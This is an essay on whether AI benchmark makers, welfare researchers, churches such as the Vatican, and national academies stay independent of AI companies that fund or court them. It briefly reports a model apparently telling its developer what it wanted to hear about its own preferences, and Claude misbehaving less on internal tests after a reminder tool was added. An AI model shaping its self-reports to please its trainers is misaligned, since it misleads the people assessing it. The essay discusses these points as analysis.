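In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December OpenAI unveiled o3, which scored just over 25% on the test, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch had kept this from the public until the day of the unveiling, and that more details came out after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong.

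Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising when it wrote the statement. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the benchmark's November announcement but received only in time for the o3 announcement.

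OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, according to a reply from Epoch reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. OpenAI may have kept its word, but no outsider could check. The promise was unwritten, and the 50 problems that would have allowed an independent test were not ready when OpenAI announced its record.

Epoch was responsible for part of the secrecy. It first stressed contractual limits, but later conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch apologised and promised to disclose sponsors and data access from the start.

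FrontierMath measures skill at mathematics, so nobody's moral judgement was at stake, but an ethics centre could sign a contract with the same kind of clause. Its readers would then weigh its report on a company without knowing that the company had paid for it. Before accepting money or access, a body should make sure that it may name the company and describe the terms from the first day.

### Eleos and the interests of a model

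Whether an AI model has interests that count morally is among the hardest questions to judge from outside. In 2025 Anthropic ran tests on whether its Claude 4 models might have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the question, made a separate assessment. According to NYU's announcement of a discussion between the two (NYU, 2025), they interviewed the model and ran experiments on its behaviour to find out what it seemed to prefer. Both warned against taking the evidence at face value.

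The warning was justified, because Anthropic had trained the model being interviewed. A company's training shapes, on purpose or by accident, how its model talks about its own feelings, so even an entirely independent interviewer may hear mostly the results of that training. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi thought that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was largely telling Anthropic what it wanted to hear about the model's preferences and experiences, and credited the model for admitting that its reports could not be trusted.

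Eleos later assessed another model, Claude Mythos Preview, again mainly through interviews. *Eleos AI Research*, a summary of the findings, reports that the model was much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on questions about its welfare. It also spoke readily of frustration and curiosity, though it often added doubts about whether it felt anything. Being less suggestible makes the model a better witness because its answers depend less on the interviewer's wording, but it doesn't settle whether the steadier answers came from something in the model or from better rehearsal.

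To separate those possibilities, an outsider would need to know what the company had trained the model to say about itself, and preferably compare versions with and without that training. Only the company can provide either. Anthropic also published Eleos's 2025 findings in its own report on the model, so a reader should ask who paid for the work and whether Eleos could have published the findings elsewhere if Anthropic had disliked them. There are few other experts, and some of them work for the labs. *The state of AI consciousness research* mentions that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ researchers on the subject.

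### Models that anyone can download

Some companies release the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, examine its internal workings, retrain it and publish the results. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a university has already downloaded, so for many purposes researchers can study these open-weight models without depending on the labs. An academy can use one to test whether a model's statements about its feelings persist after retraining.

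Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, and each month of that lag may matter more than it once did. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If that is right, and other labs are moving at a similar pace, labs now make roughly as much progress in one month as they did in two then.

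For most moral questions the lag hardly matters. A body that wants to know whether chatbots flatter lonely people can reach a useful general verdict by studying an open model. It can't conclude that ChatGPT behaves in the same way, because two models with equal scores may have been trained quite differently. It also usually can't learn from the weights what data a company used, what its staff worried about, how customers use its products or what unreleased models it is running. A body judging OpenAI's or Anthropic's conduct will therefore learn very little from another company's model.

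Free models can also create dependence. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing. Of these, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had made nearly all of those models. Companies produced 13.3% of the field's papers that year but more than three times that share of the work the sampled papers relied on most. The researchers caution that heavy reliance does not prove capture.

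That survey describes the field just before ChatGPT appeared. Bosten and Kleinberg's later figures show company staff writing more of the papers, but do not measure which tools the papers depended on. The choice of tools can matter to a moral judge too. If one or two firms supply the open models that academics can afford to run, those firms' release decisions will influence which behaviour ethicists study. If a firm stops releasing weights, ethicists will be left studying an ageing model.

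## Churches and other religious bodies

Religious bodies need less from AI labs than most outside judges do, because they can answer many of their questions from public facts, and few religious bodies rely on the industry for funding. But clergy and technology executives have been meeting since about 2016, and in May 2026 a co-founder of Anthropic sat on the platform while Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI.

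### Who pays churches, and who chooses their leaders

The Holy See, which governs the Catholic Church, reported income of about €1.2 billion for 2024, from sources including dioceses, individual donors, property, investments and a children's hospital. Peter's Pence, the yearly collection for the pope, raised about €54m in donations, roughly a quarter of it in the United States. Losing one technology company's goodwill would barely affect these finances. The Vatican does work with such companies. In 2024, for example, Microsoft, the French firm Iconem and the office that maintains St Peter's Basilica unveiled a digital model they had made of the building.

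The total can mislead, because the people who speak for the Church on AI often work in small offices or partner institutes, where a modest gift matters much more. The Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture, for example, is a joint venture between a Vatican department and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. The center is named after Mike Markkula, an early investor in Apple, who endowed it together with his wife. Their gift is decades old and is weak evidence of anyone's views on AI, but a funding check has to cover small bodies like these.

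Cardinals elect the pope in secret, and no company or government has a vote. In 1903 a cardinal announced Austria's veto of a leading candidate. The cardinals elected Pius X instead, and he forbade such vetoes. A pope serves until he dies or resigns and can publish what he likes. The bodies that advise him do not have the same protection. In 2016 Pope Francis approved new statutes that ended the term of every member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, and he then appointed a new membership. The academy, which later sponsored the Vatican's best-known agreement with technology companies, is about as independent of the pope as Bush's bioethics council was of the White House.

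Other religious bodies answer to very different people.

| Body | Main income | Who chooses its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Holy See | Donations, property, investments, hospital income | Cardinals elect the pope, who appoints the senior officials |
| Church of England | Parishioners' gifts and a large endowment | The Crown appoints bishops, in practice on a church commission's nomination |
| Large churches in Germany | A tax that the state collects from their members | Synods or cathedral chapters, with the pope's approval for Catholic bishops |
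| Southern Baptist Convention | Gifts from member congregations | Delegates from the congregations |
| Diyanet, Turkey's directorate of religious affairs | The state budget | The president of Turkey |

If the Diyanet, a Turkish state agency, approved of the Turkish police using face recognition, its verdict would carry little weight, whatever its reasoning. Congregations can also punish religious bodies for their judgements. In June 2025 about 43% of delegates at the Southern Baptists' annual meeting voted to abolish the convention's own ethics commission, which had published a set of principles on AI in 2019. The dispute was mostly about other political questions, but the vote gives the commission's staff a reason to avoid verdicts that offend the churches.

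### Ten years of conversations

Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) traces the Vatican's ties with AI companies to the Minerva Dialogues, conversations in Rome that began around 2016. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, took part. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had private audiences with Pope Francis. Francis asked Paul Tighe, a bishop in the Vatican's culture department, to follow up approaches from business leaders, and Tighe became a regular speaker at technology conferences. The companies wanted something from the Church in these meetings, so it was in a stronger position than an evaluator asking a company for access to a model.

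In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister signed it, endorsing six principles that include transparency, inclusion and impartiality. The Call provides for no inspector or penalty, so a company could sign it without changing any of its products. Short lists of principles that nearly everyone accepts also helped push theologians out of American bioethics.

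Catholic ethicists were also advising companies privately. In 2018 Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center, was helping Google and others develop ethics materials. He told Religion News Service that there were other companies "that we still can't talk about", and that some of them have had trouble with ethics. This confidentiality prevents advisers from warning the public about those companies.

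Anthropic's approach began in October 2025, when a colleague emailed to introduce Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, to Chris Olah, an atheist who was "looking for Catholic voices" on the ethics of AI. Camosy contacted Green, who visited Anthropic in December with Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and co-founder of the joint institute with the Vatican. In January 2026 Anthropic published the constitution it uses to shape how its model Claude behaves, and named Green, McGuire and Tighe among the outside commenters. Tighe was by then secretary of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education.

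Longer meetings followed. About 15 religious thinkers attended one in late March, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, and one in late April included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Fauria that at her session Anthropic explained its models in lay terms and the guests then responded. She was impressed by how seriously its staff took religion. Green said his group had unusual access to the programmers. Still, the guests learned about Claude mainly from the people who had made it, which is often how dependence on a lab starts.

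Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Bahá'í faith, describes the April gathering in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026). Company staff, investors, rabbis and Buddhist teachers attended. One participant told the group that she had once written to Claude that it could take all the time it needed, and that Claude had replied with something close to gratitude. "The room got quiet," Nicholas writes. An afternoon like that can affect how people think about a company even if nobody pays them.

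Green recalled that participants were unsure what should happen next, and asked "what do we do with this information". One suggestion was to offer Claude something like the Catholic sacrament of confession, so that it could admit a mistake and be forgiven. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes an experiment that came out of a session with scholars of neuroscience and character. The company gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions and misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though Anthropic had not yet worked out how much of the improvement came simply from pausing. Both ideas aim to make Claude behave well. Camosy says that participants also discussed AI's role in war and how much labour it should replace, but Anthropic's account mentions no advice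 to stop doing anything.

### The theologians in court

In early 2026 the American Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the government use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March, 14 Catholic scholars supported Anthropic's request that a federal appeals court suspend the decision while reviewing it, in the *Brief of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists as Amici Curiae* (2026). They said the company "was acting as a responsible and moral corporate citizen", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. They added that they did not necessarily support Anthropic or the goals of AI development, the news site Zeale reported.

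Camosy led the effort behind the brief, and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown* lists Green among the signers. Both had attended Anthropic's meetings. American appeal rules require private groups that file such briefs to state whether one of the parties wrote or paid for them, but don't require them to disclose unpaid advice or invitations.

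The scholars' position was much older than their contact with the company, though. Vatican diplomats have argued against autonomous weapons at the United Nations since at least 2014, and in June 2024 Francis told the G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Anthropic had adopted a view the Church already held, at least for its own product. The meetings would be much more troubling if the theologians had defended Anthropic on a point where Catholic teaching was silent or against it.

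### What Leo wrote about the industry

Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He released it ten days later. If a decade of meetings had made the Vatican lenient, its teaching on corporate power should show it.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) starts from subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong as close as possible to the people they affect. The principle is best known as a protection against an overbearing state, but in paragraph 71 Leo argues that in the digital world a few large companies are most likely to overreach. He asks for independent checks on them, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress. In paragraph 95 he warns that when a few companies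 control platforms, data and computing power, their power tends to "evade public oversight".

Paragraph 106 goes further than the Rome Call. Leo writes that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract" and calls for strong laws and independent oversight. He adds that adopting AI more slowly can sometimes be a form of responsible care. In the next three paragraphs he argues that communities should help oversee AI, that data should not be controlled by private owners alone, and that a more moral AI is not enough if its morality is "determined by a few". In paragraph 110 he calls for people to "disarm" AI, by which he means ending the race for dominance and rejecting the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern".

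The remark about morality comes close to describing Anthropic's method, in which the company writes a constitution, chooses the people who comment on it and trains Claude on the result. Leo's objection therefore applies to a process in which one of his own bishops took part. He does not oppose writing down values for an AI, but he insists on open discussion of them and on shared standards of justice. Comments from people Anthropic invites fall well short of that.

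These paragraphs would be stronger evidence of independence if they named anyone. Leo refers to small, influential groups and "new monopolies of AI", so every company can assume he means its competitors. Olah (2026) thanks the pope in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* and agrees that AI development is too concentrated in a few wealthy nations. He would have found it harder to applaud a request that Anthropic stop a specific practice.

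The political scientist Kyle Saunders makes a more specific accusation in *AIPolitics 17*, subtitled "Anthropic Wrote the Papal Encyclical". He points out that Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" rather than "built" and their internal workings as still unknown, a framing Olah's research has used for years. Leo also asks for deeper scientific research into how the models work, which is Olah's field. The resemblance is real, but researchers at many organisations would agree that nobody designs every detail of a modern model, and a pope has to rely on others for facts about AI.

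The borrowed description would suggest capture if the encyclical had also adopted the company's conclusions, but it did not do so on the subject Olah cared about most. Olah told his audience that his team had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and asked for continuing discernment about what the models are. Leo had already written in paragraph 99 that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain. The encyclical's main criticism is also older than the Church's friendship with the industry, since Francis attacked the rule of technology and profit in 2015, before the Minerva Dialogues began.

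### The charge of pope-washing

*Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* (McLellan, 2026) reports that Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, and that a senior Vatican source conceded that the Church did not usually invite an outsider. Critics asked whether inviting an Anthropic co-founder was "pope-washing", a kind of ethics washing in which a company appears with religious leaders in the hope that customers will overlook its conduct. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and the American military had reportedly used its technology during strikes on Iran.

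Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, called the unease about Olah's appearance a "valid concern". He credited Anthropic with doing things that its rivals don't, but worried that the event might seem to endorse building superintelligent AI as long as somebody can tell what it is thinking, even though nobody yet knows how to control it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru founded, objects more broadly to the talks between companies and faith leaders. Baker thinks they take for granted that the companies will build these systems, so the only question left is how to make them good.

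By sharing a stage with Anthropic, Leo also made it easier for the company's opponents to dismiss him as a partisan in an argument between companies. Anthropic favours regulation, as Leo does, and had given $20m to a political group that supports candidates who agree. David Sacks, President Trump's lead adviser on AI, accuses the company of trying to capture its regulators, much as Stigler thought industries did, by scaring people.

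Green told Scientific American that the meetings were sincere and "not ethics washing", since religious thinkers would soon have spotted a pretence. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* reports that he also thought Olah was "probably the right person" to invite from the industry. Camosy expected Olah's presence to give the encyclical credibility in Silicon Valley. McGuire said that technology leaders were asking for partnership because their own work worried them, and that refusing would be "morally reprehensible". All three had been Anthropic's guests and know its staff far better than the critics do. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it is worth asking whether executives mean what they say, and would look instead at their actions and business incentives.

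Anthropic may have gained respectability from the launch without influencing Pope Leo's judgement. A company can use an independent judge for ethics washing, and in some ways such a judge is more useful to it than a captured one. Leo's language that day showed little sign of deference. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) report in *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* that he used those words at an event Anthropic attended.

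The risk of capture is greater for the next verdict. The senior source told McLellan that the invitation expressed a desire to "participate more fully" in discussions of AI, and people who want to stay in a conversation have a reason to be polite. American bishops are now in a similar position. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reports that they have formed an AI task force and met technology leaders. The best evidence of independence would be a public rebuke of a former guest company for something specific. Bishops could help readers judge their independence by publishing whom they met and who paid for the travel.

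### Other faiths and the Faith-AI Covenant

Several religious bodies had views on AI before any company asked for them. The commission issued its principles in 2019, and the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution in 2023 urging members to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies before those technologies changed their churches. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints states in its handbook that AI can help with learning and teaching but can't replace divine inspiration. This is guidance for members, not a judgement on AI companies, and readers should check which of the two a religious statement offers.

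Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism have no equivalent of a pope, so anyone who quotes "the Muslim view" or "the Buddhist view" of AI is usually quoting one council or teacher. It therefore matters who appointed them. Muslim and Jewish leaders signed the Rome Call in 2023. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, the Muslim signatory, chaired the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates, and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz sat on the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, a state institution. Buddhist and Hindu representatives signed in Hiroshima in 2024. The signatures show that the principles are widely acceptable, but they are much weaker evidence that the signatories would criticise their own governments' use of AI.

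The Faith-AI Covenant raises the same problem. Religious leaders and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies held its first meeting in New York in late April 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* lists Hindu, Bahá'í, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Mormon participants. Later meetings took place in Paris and Nairobi, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) announced a fourth in Singapore for 4 December. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) reports that Christian, Muslim and interfaith leaders discussed radicalisation, young people's well-being and how AI represents African languages and values, a subject that a Silicon Valley panel might well have missed.

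The organiser, the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, has ties to the UAE government. UAE Ministry of Interior's *Saif bin Zayed Inaugurates Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities* (2018) records that the country's interior minister launched its first forum under the patronage of Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who is now the UAE's president. Aletihad's *Nahyan bin Mubarak inaugurates GNRC sixth forum* (2024) reports that another minister opened a forum the alliance hosted that year. Patronage doesn't prove that the state funds the alliance or writes its conclusions. But MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, so the alliance's patron has a financial interest in the industry the Covenant is supposed to guide. The alliance's accounts, and what the Covenant says about surveillance by governments, would help a reader judge its independence.

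The Covenant aims to create norms that companies will follow. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a leading partner in the project, argues that "regulation can't keep up" and that religious leaders have experience in keeping people morally safe. Leo takes nearly the opposite view, that ethical commitments without robust law leave the people who control AI to set the rules. Agreeing on norms will also be hard. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended the first meeting, said that religious communities "see priorities differently", and a text acceptable to every faith and every company may end up as general as the Rome Call.

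### Religion as a book of rules

Webb Keane, an anthropologist who objects to companies treating religion as a store of principles, told Fauria that people conventionally see religion as a "rule book". That view fits scripture-based traditions, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, much better than traditions centred on ritual or relationships. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies, argues that European scholars drew the boundaries of "Buddhism" and "Hinduism", whose practitioners had not previously treated them as clearly separate systems. Inviting one representative of each may therefore look more diverse than it is.

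Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, argues that a living tradition absorbs outside ideas gradually, and worries that AI instead "throws it all together" until the result makes sense of none of them. Anthropic replies that it doesn't want Claude to adopt any one tradition's worldview and is looking for careful thinking about how good character forms. Sullivan's account suggests that the discussions went beyond a request for rules.

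Even if Keane is wrong about the meetings, his objection bears on independence. When Leo publishes an encyclical, readers get the whole argument, including the parts that no company would want. But if a theologian advises on a model's character, the company remains the judge, because it decides which parts of the advice to use and nobody outside can trace them in the finished model. Clergy who want their contribution to count as independent judgement should publish it themselves.

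### Whether doctrine is a form of capture

Capture requires a change of position, and a doctrine settled centuries before AI existed cannot have changed to please an AI company. This holds even if, as a secular reader may suspect, a church's conclusions are fixed before it looks at the evidence. Fixed teaching also makes capture easier to detect. If a bishop began to justify autonomous weapons after visiting an arms maker, anyone could compare the new position with what the Church had taught before.

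But members and leaders can capture their own institution, and a church has an interest in never having been wrong. In the 1960s a papal commission on birth control reported that most of its members favoured allowing contraception. The minority argued, among other things, that the Church could not have erred so gravely for so long. In 1968 Paul VI kept the ban, which considerably weakened his authority among ordinary Catholics. His decision went against the Church's interest in popularity but served its interest in keeping papal teaching consistent. Doctrine can still change. In 2018 Francis revised the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, to declare the death penalty inadmissible.

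The encyclical's weakest passage shows the same difficulty. In paragraph 98 Leo accepts that scientists do not yet know how AI systems represent and process information internally. In paragraph 99 he says that these systems have no experiences, no moral conscience and no understanding of what they produce. He may have good philosophical grounds, such as the view that experience requires a living body, but scientists' ignorance does not support his claim. The Church's teaching that human beings are made in God's image also gives him a strong reason to want this answer. A reader can test any religious verdict by asking which discovery would change it. It seems that no discovery would change Leo's view on whether AI could have interests of its own, so his verdict is independent of Anthropic but is little evidence about Claude. A settled tradition is much less of a handicap on questions where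 no new fact about the machine is in dispute, such as who should control data.

### Scandals, and people who don't believe

Churches that tell companies to be accountable have often avoided accountability themselves. Bishops in many countries moved abusive priests from parish to parish and kept complaints secret. Leo admits part of this in paragraphs 86 to 89, where he applies the Church's social teaching to the Church itself and calls on it to listen to victims of abuse, make reparation and prevent more harm. His demands on the Church are still milder than his demands on technology companies. He writes that AI needs independent oversight, but that regular assessments of church leaders should be "tools for learning and correction" and not judgements on individuals.

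The Catholic Church has sometimes accepted independent investigation. In 2018 the French bishops and religious orders asked Jean-Marc Sauvé, a retired senior judge, to investigate sexual abuse in the Church since 1950. He chose the members of his commission himself, and in 2021 it estimated that clergy and members of religious orders had abused about 216,000 children. People could ask an AI company that claims to want outside judgement whether it would give an investigator the same freedom.

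Hypocrisy doesn't make an argument false. Someone who judges Pope Leo's case for independent checks on its merits can accept it whatever his bishops did, and may think the Church's history shows why powerful institutions shouldn't police themselves. Someone who relies on his authority has more reason to hesitate, especially when the Church has a stake, as it would in judging AI in Catholic schools and hospitals. The scandals are much better evidence of how the Church judges itself than of how it would judge Microsoft.

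A minister in a country of many faiths cannot tell citizens to accept a policy because the pope teaches it. Pope Leo addresses "all men and women of our time", and some of his reasoning doesn't depend on faith. A parliamentary report could equally well make his argument that companies will impose their own moral vision unless the public can debate it. But his claims about grace and the human person persuade mainly people who already share his premises. A religious verdict doesn't guarantee obedience even among believers, since many Catholics ignore the ban on contraception. An official can use the arguments that don't rely on doctrine and treat the rest as evidence of what many citizens may believe.

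## Academies and universities

Officials who need arguments that don't rest on doctrine usually turn to scholars. They can commission a committee report from a national academy or consult an individual university ethicist. An academy depends mostly on funding from the government that orders its reports, while an ethicist's research centre has to find its own donors.

### How an academy reaches a verdict

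A national academy is a society of eminent scholars who elect their own new members. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which grew out of a body Congress chartered in 1863, also advise the government. Usually a federal agency asks a question and pays for the study. The academies agree on a written task with the agency, choose a committee of unpaid volunteers and invite the public to comment on the nominees. Their conflict-of-interest rules exclude anyone with a financial stake in the question unless the conflict is unavoidable (National Academy of Medicine, 2023). The rules also restrict members' ties to the sponsor. Outside experts review the draft before release, and the sponsor cannot edit it. Since 1997 federal law has barred agencies from using the advice of an academy committee that an agency managed or controlled.

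The sponsor still chooses the question, but the answer isn't always comfortable for the sponsor. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, which both use face recognition, paid for an academies report on it, published in January 2024. The committee found that the law had not kept up with the technology and recommended that the federal government act.

Committees try to reach consensus, which suits findings of fact better than moral verdicts. A police chief and a civil liberties lawyer can agree that face recognition needs rules long before they agree on whether the police should scan a crowd at all. As a result, committees often don't say whether a practice should be forbidden.

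### The Sackler gifts

Between 2000 and 2017 the National Academy of Sciences accepted about $19m from members of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. According to *National Sciences Academy Asks Court to Strip Sackler Name From Endowment*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Culture Newspaper, Jillian Sackler, whose husband Arthur died years before OxyContin went on sale, gave $5m. The branch of the family involved in running Purdue gave the rest from 2008 onwards.

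During those years the academies were advising the government on pain. In 2011 a committee estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain, a figure that drug companies used in their sales campaigns. Steinbrook (2023), in *Outrage of the Month*, calls the estimate vastly inflated. He also notes that a $10m Sackler gift arrived around the time the academies were forming a new committee on prescription opioids. The academies removed four people from that committee because of their ties to opioid makers, and the committee published its report in 2017.

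The academies replied that no Sackler money had paid for any of this advice. The National Institutes of Health paid for the 2011 study and the Food and Drug Administration for the 2017 one, while the gifts went to a research prize, scientific meetings and public lectures. The National Academies' *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) adds that the National Academy of Sciences had listed the donations in its annual treasurer's reports. The National Academy of Medicine also stressed that the money went to a separate academy. This is the weakest part of the defence, because the Institute of Medicine, which wrote the 2011 report, was then part of the academy that took the money.

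There is no evidence that the gifts changed a report. The estimate of 100 million came from a new analysis of a government survey, and an earlier international study had found a similar rate. The critics had a stronger case about who sat on the committees. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Members press National Academies on Sackler donations*, more than 75 academy members, eight of them Nobel laureates, asked how people whose non-profits Purdue had heavily funded came to advise the government on opioids. The academies had found no conflicts among the 19 members of the 2011 committee. A check on members' own finances can easily miss money that reaches them through a charity they run.

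The academy froze the Sackler funds in 2019, but they stayed invested and grew to about $30m. The original gift agreements restricted what it could do with the money, and it waited until April 2024 to ask a court for permission to take the Sackler name off four funds and merge them, according to the National Academies' *NAS Seeks Court’s Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds* (2024). A spokesman for Raymond Sackler's family replied that they would have agreed if anyone had asked. An academy that accepts a gift from an AI company should write into the agreement how it can drop the donor's name and spend the money on something else.

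Technology money already reaches the academies. In October 2026 they gave out $640,000 in science communication awards named after Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and his wife Wendy, in partnership with the couple's organisation, Schmidt Sciences (National Academies, 2026). The sum is small, but some winners are journalists who may later write about the academies or Schmidt's industry. Mogensen disclosed her 2024 prize at the end of *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*, a Scientific American article on the academies.

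### When the government is the payer

The Sacklers had little money to withdraw from the academies, but the federal government supplies about 70% of their funding. In 2025 the academies lost more than 50 federal contracts, which Chiang, writing for GeneOnline, valued at $40m. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that the academies' operating arm cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and spent 14% less on its own work, such as committee meetings and salaries.

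The Trump administration was cancelling science grants everywhere, and the academies were already in financial trouble, so not all of this was punishment. Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*, reports deficits of $63m in 2022 and $40m in 2023. But the cuts showed the academies' leaders what they could lose by offending the administration again.

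In August 2025, when the administration was trying to repeal the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the academies launched a quick review of the evidence. They concluded that the harm was "beyond scientific dispute", which contradicted the position of their largest funder, the federal government. Republicans in Congress objected to the review before it was finished. The House Oversight Committee's *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin* (2026) shows that Republicans were still pressing the academies about it a year later, including about an internal message asking for funding.

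The academies were less firm about a climate science chapter in a reference manual for judges, which they had produced with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts. Early in 2026 the Center removed the chapter after 27 Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased against oil companies. Marcia McNutt, then the academies' president, said in a message of 26 February, quoted by the Nebraska Attorney General (2026), that the chapter would stay on the academy's website. In March the attorneys general asked the government to revoke the academies' grants. On 20 July President Trump said he was ordering officials to look at the academies' funding. On 7 August the academy took the chapter down while it reviewed how the chapter had been produced, according to *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review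 process* (Clark, 2026).

The academy said the review concerned its own procedures, not the validity of climate science. An honest review might find a fault, although the authors say that scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter as strictly as the others. But the complaints about process were already months old when the academy acted on them, less than three weeks after the president's threat. The same month, it hired a lobbying firm led by a former Republican senator. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of its studies, told Zhang that the leaders had tried to "keep a low profile" to avoid angering the administration, and that this had done nothing to limit the attacks.

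Both disputes were about science, where the academies could point to measurements. They would have a weaker defence if a committee concluded that the government ought not to use AI to pick targets or screen immigrants. Private money could make them less dependent on the government, but it also draws criticism. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reports that critics of one climate committee objected to its sponsors, among them the Bezos Earth Fund. An academy in this position could probably withstand pressure from an AI company acting alone, since no such company pays for much of its work, but it would find it much harder to withstand a government that had taken the company's side.

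### The Royal Society and one of its fellows

Britain's national science academy, the Royal Society, elected Elon Musk a fellow in 2018. Musk controls the AI company that makes the chatbot Grok. By early 2025 he was leading deep cuts to American research funding and had called a British MP a "rape genocide apologist". Almost 3,500 scientists signed an open letter by the biologist Stephen Curry asking the Society to deal with breaches of its code of conduct. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, called for Musk's expulsion (Fortune, 2025).

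More than 150 fellows of the Royal Society met on 3 March without reaching a decision on Elon Musk. Later that month, the Society decided against disciplinary action amid fears that it "could do more harm than good" for science and the academy, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship* (2025). In September, Musk told a far-right rally in London by video link that "violence is coming to you". The Society's council reconsidered his case and ruled out expulsion. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society will not expel Musk over anti-immigration comments* (2025), its president said it was not the Society's role to police fellows' personal political opinions.

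The reason given in October is respectable. An academy that expelled people for their politics would soon look like a political party, and its reports would lose readers who voted the other way. When BBC News published *Elon Musk sparks crisis talks at UK's elite Royal Society*, only about 60 of the Society's roughly 1,700 fellows had signed Curry's letter. Curry's argument, however, was about conduct. He told the BBC that Musk was free to say what he liked as a private individual, but that a fellow has a responsibility to promote the pursuit of truth. In Occam's Typewriter's *A year of inaction* (2026), he was still asking the Society to act.

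The fear of doing more harm than good, which shaped the decision in March, bears more directly on independence, because it concerns how a verdict would harm the Society rather than whether Musk had broken the code. Dorothy Bishop, the first fellow to resign over the matter, said the Society had consulted lawyers about both of her complaints, and she thought it might have feared legal action. Musk could have some hold over the Society without funding it, because he was rich enough to sue.

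This tested how the Society treats a powerful fellow, not its judgement on AI, since nobody had asked it to rule on his company. But academies elect people for achievement, and much recent achievement in AI has happened inside companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is also a fellow, so a Royal Society committee judging DeepMind would be judging a colleague whom its members have good reason to admire. Kwak expected cultural capture in this kind of setting.

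### University ethics centres and the Grey Hoodie study

A professor at a university ethics centre can publish without a committee's consent. If she thinks companies should not sell AI companions to children, she can say so without weakening the claim to get 15 people to sign it. But she speaks only for herself, and her centre may depend on whatever grants its staff can raise.

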